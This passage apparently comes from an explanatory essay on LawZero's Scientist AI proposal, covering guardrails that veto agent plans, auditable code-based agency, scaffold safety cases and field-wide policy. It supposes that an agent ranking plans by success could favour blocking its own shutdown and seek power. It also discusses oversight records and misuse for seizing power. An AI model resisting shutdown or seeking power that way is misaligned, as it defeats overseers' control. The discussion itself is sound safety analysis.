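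The Guardrail could withhold the plan if the designers had listed launching an unsafe agent as a harm and the Predictor estimated that the added risk was high enough. But if the Guardrail blocked every plan that involved an agent, companies that want agents would have a reason to remove it.

LawZero replies that an agent's goals and choices belong in code that people can inspect, not in learned weights. For limited tasks, this is much safer. Suppose an agent orders laboratory supplies from three approved companies and may spend $500 a week. An auditor can read both limits, test what happens when an order comes to $501, and lower the spending limit without retraining anything. If a model had instead learned to be careful with money, the auditor would have to infer the limit from its behaviour and could not be sure that it would still apply next week.

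The reply is weaker when the goal is open-ended. An auditor may find and fully understand an instruction to choose the plan most likely to cure a disease, but still not know which plans the system will choose. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that even innocuous goals can lead an agent to seek power and its own survival, because both are useful for almost any purpose. That warning applies whether the goal is in the weights or in the code. An honest Predictor might correctly estimate that a plan is more likely to succeed if it prevents anyone from shutting the system down, and code that ranks plans by their chance of success would then favour a plan that does so.

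Explicit agency still has an advantage here, because the code can record the plan and its estimated harm before the agent acts. That record helps only if a person or the guardrail detects the danger in time. An agent that considered thousands of plans an hour would produce more records than people could read, so they would depend mainly on the guardrail and its definition of harm.

An agent with open-ended goals needs a separate safety case for its scaffold. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed such safety cases as future work. The safety case would have to show that the definition of harm withstands a search for loopholes, that blocking an action leaves the world in a safe state, and that the combined risk stays within its limit for as long as the agent runs. It would also have to identify who can change the code. The existing theorem could support one step of this argument, the claim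 that the Predictor's harm estimates are unlikely to contain a coordinated slant.

### A policy of building predictors instead of agents

The fourth use is a policy for the whole field. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues used the precautionary principle to argue for it. The principle calls for caution when an action could cause a catastrophe of unknown likelihood. They described companies and countries as caught in a race to build agents, and said only global coordination could stop the race. They hoped coordination would be easier if people could get many of the benefits of AI more safely.

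A policy of avoiding agents needs the system claim to be true of almost every deployed system. A hospital that uses a guardrail benefits even if other hospitals don't use one, but the policy can fail because of a single developer. If nine of ten capable companies built only predictors and the tenth built a dangerous agent, the nine would have given up revenue without removing the danger. The policy also fails if many users turn their predictors into agents.

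By 2026, Bengio was arguing for a less strict policy. He told 80,000 Hours that companies take excessive risks partly because they know of no method that is both competitive and strongly guaranteed to be safe. If one existed, he said, most companies would want it, and governments would find it easier to regulate the rest. This policy would let developers keep using agents, but it would need the scaffold safety case that the 2026 paper leaves for later.

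It would also need the method to be ready soon. Wiblin reports critics' concern that the Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because the most advanced AI systems are improving so fast and cost so much to match. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and expected to reach hundreds of millions soon with help from governments. Bengio said an agentic version would need about as much computing power as the leading models, which LawZero could not afford. He hopes small demonstrations will persuade companies or governments to pay for a large one, and that an early guardrail will reduce the risk in the meantime.

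Wiblin also asked Bengio about the reasons many safety researchers give for preferring to improve existing systems. In Wiblin's illustration, fixing the worst problems in current AI might reduce the chance of disaster from 50 percent to 10 percent, so replacing those systems with a perfectly safe design would remove only the last 10 points. Bengio replied that people can do both, and that developing an alternative would cost a fraction of what companies already spend. This is a good argument for funding research on the Scientist AI, but a weaker one for halting work on agents in its favour, because nobody yet knows whether a full-scale Predictor would be as honest or as capable as LawZero expects.

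No property of the weights can protect the policy from people who intend harm. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the AI to fend for itself. He also said that a small group using AI to seize lasting power is now probably a more likely catastrophe than an accidental loss of control, because he sees a technical way to avoid the accident. He proposes a treaty in which countries agree to develop advanced AI safely, not to use it to dominate others and to share its benefits. Without such limits, an honest Predictor could help a would-be dictator defeat opponents by accurately forecasting what they will do.
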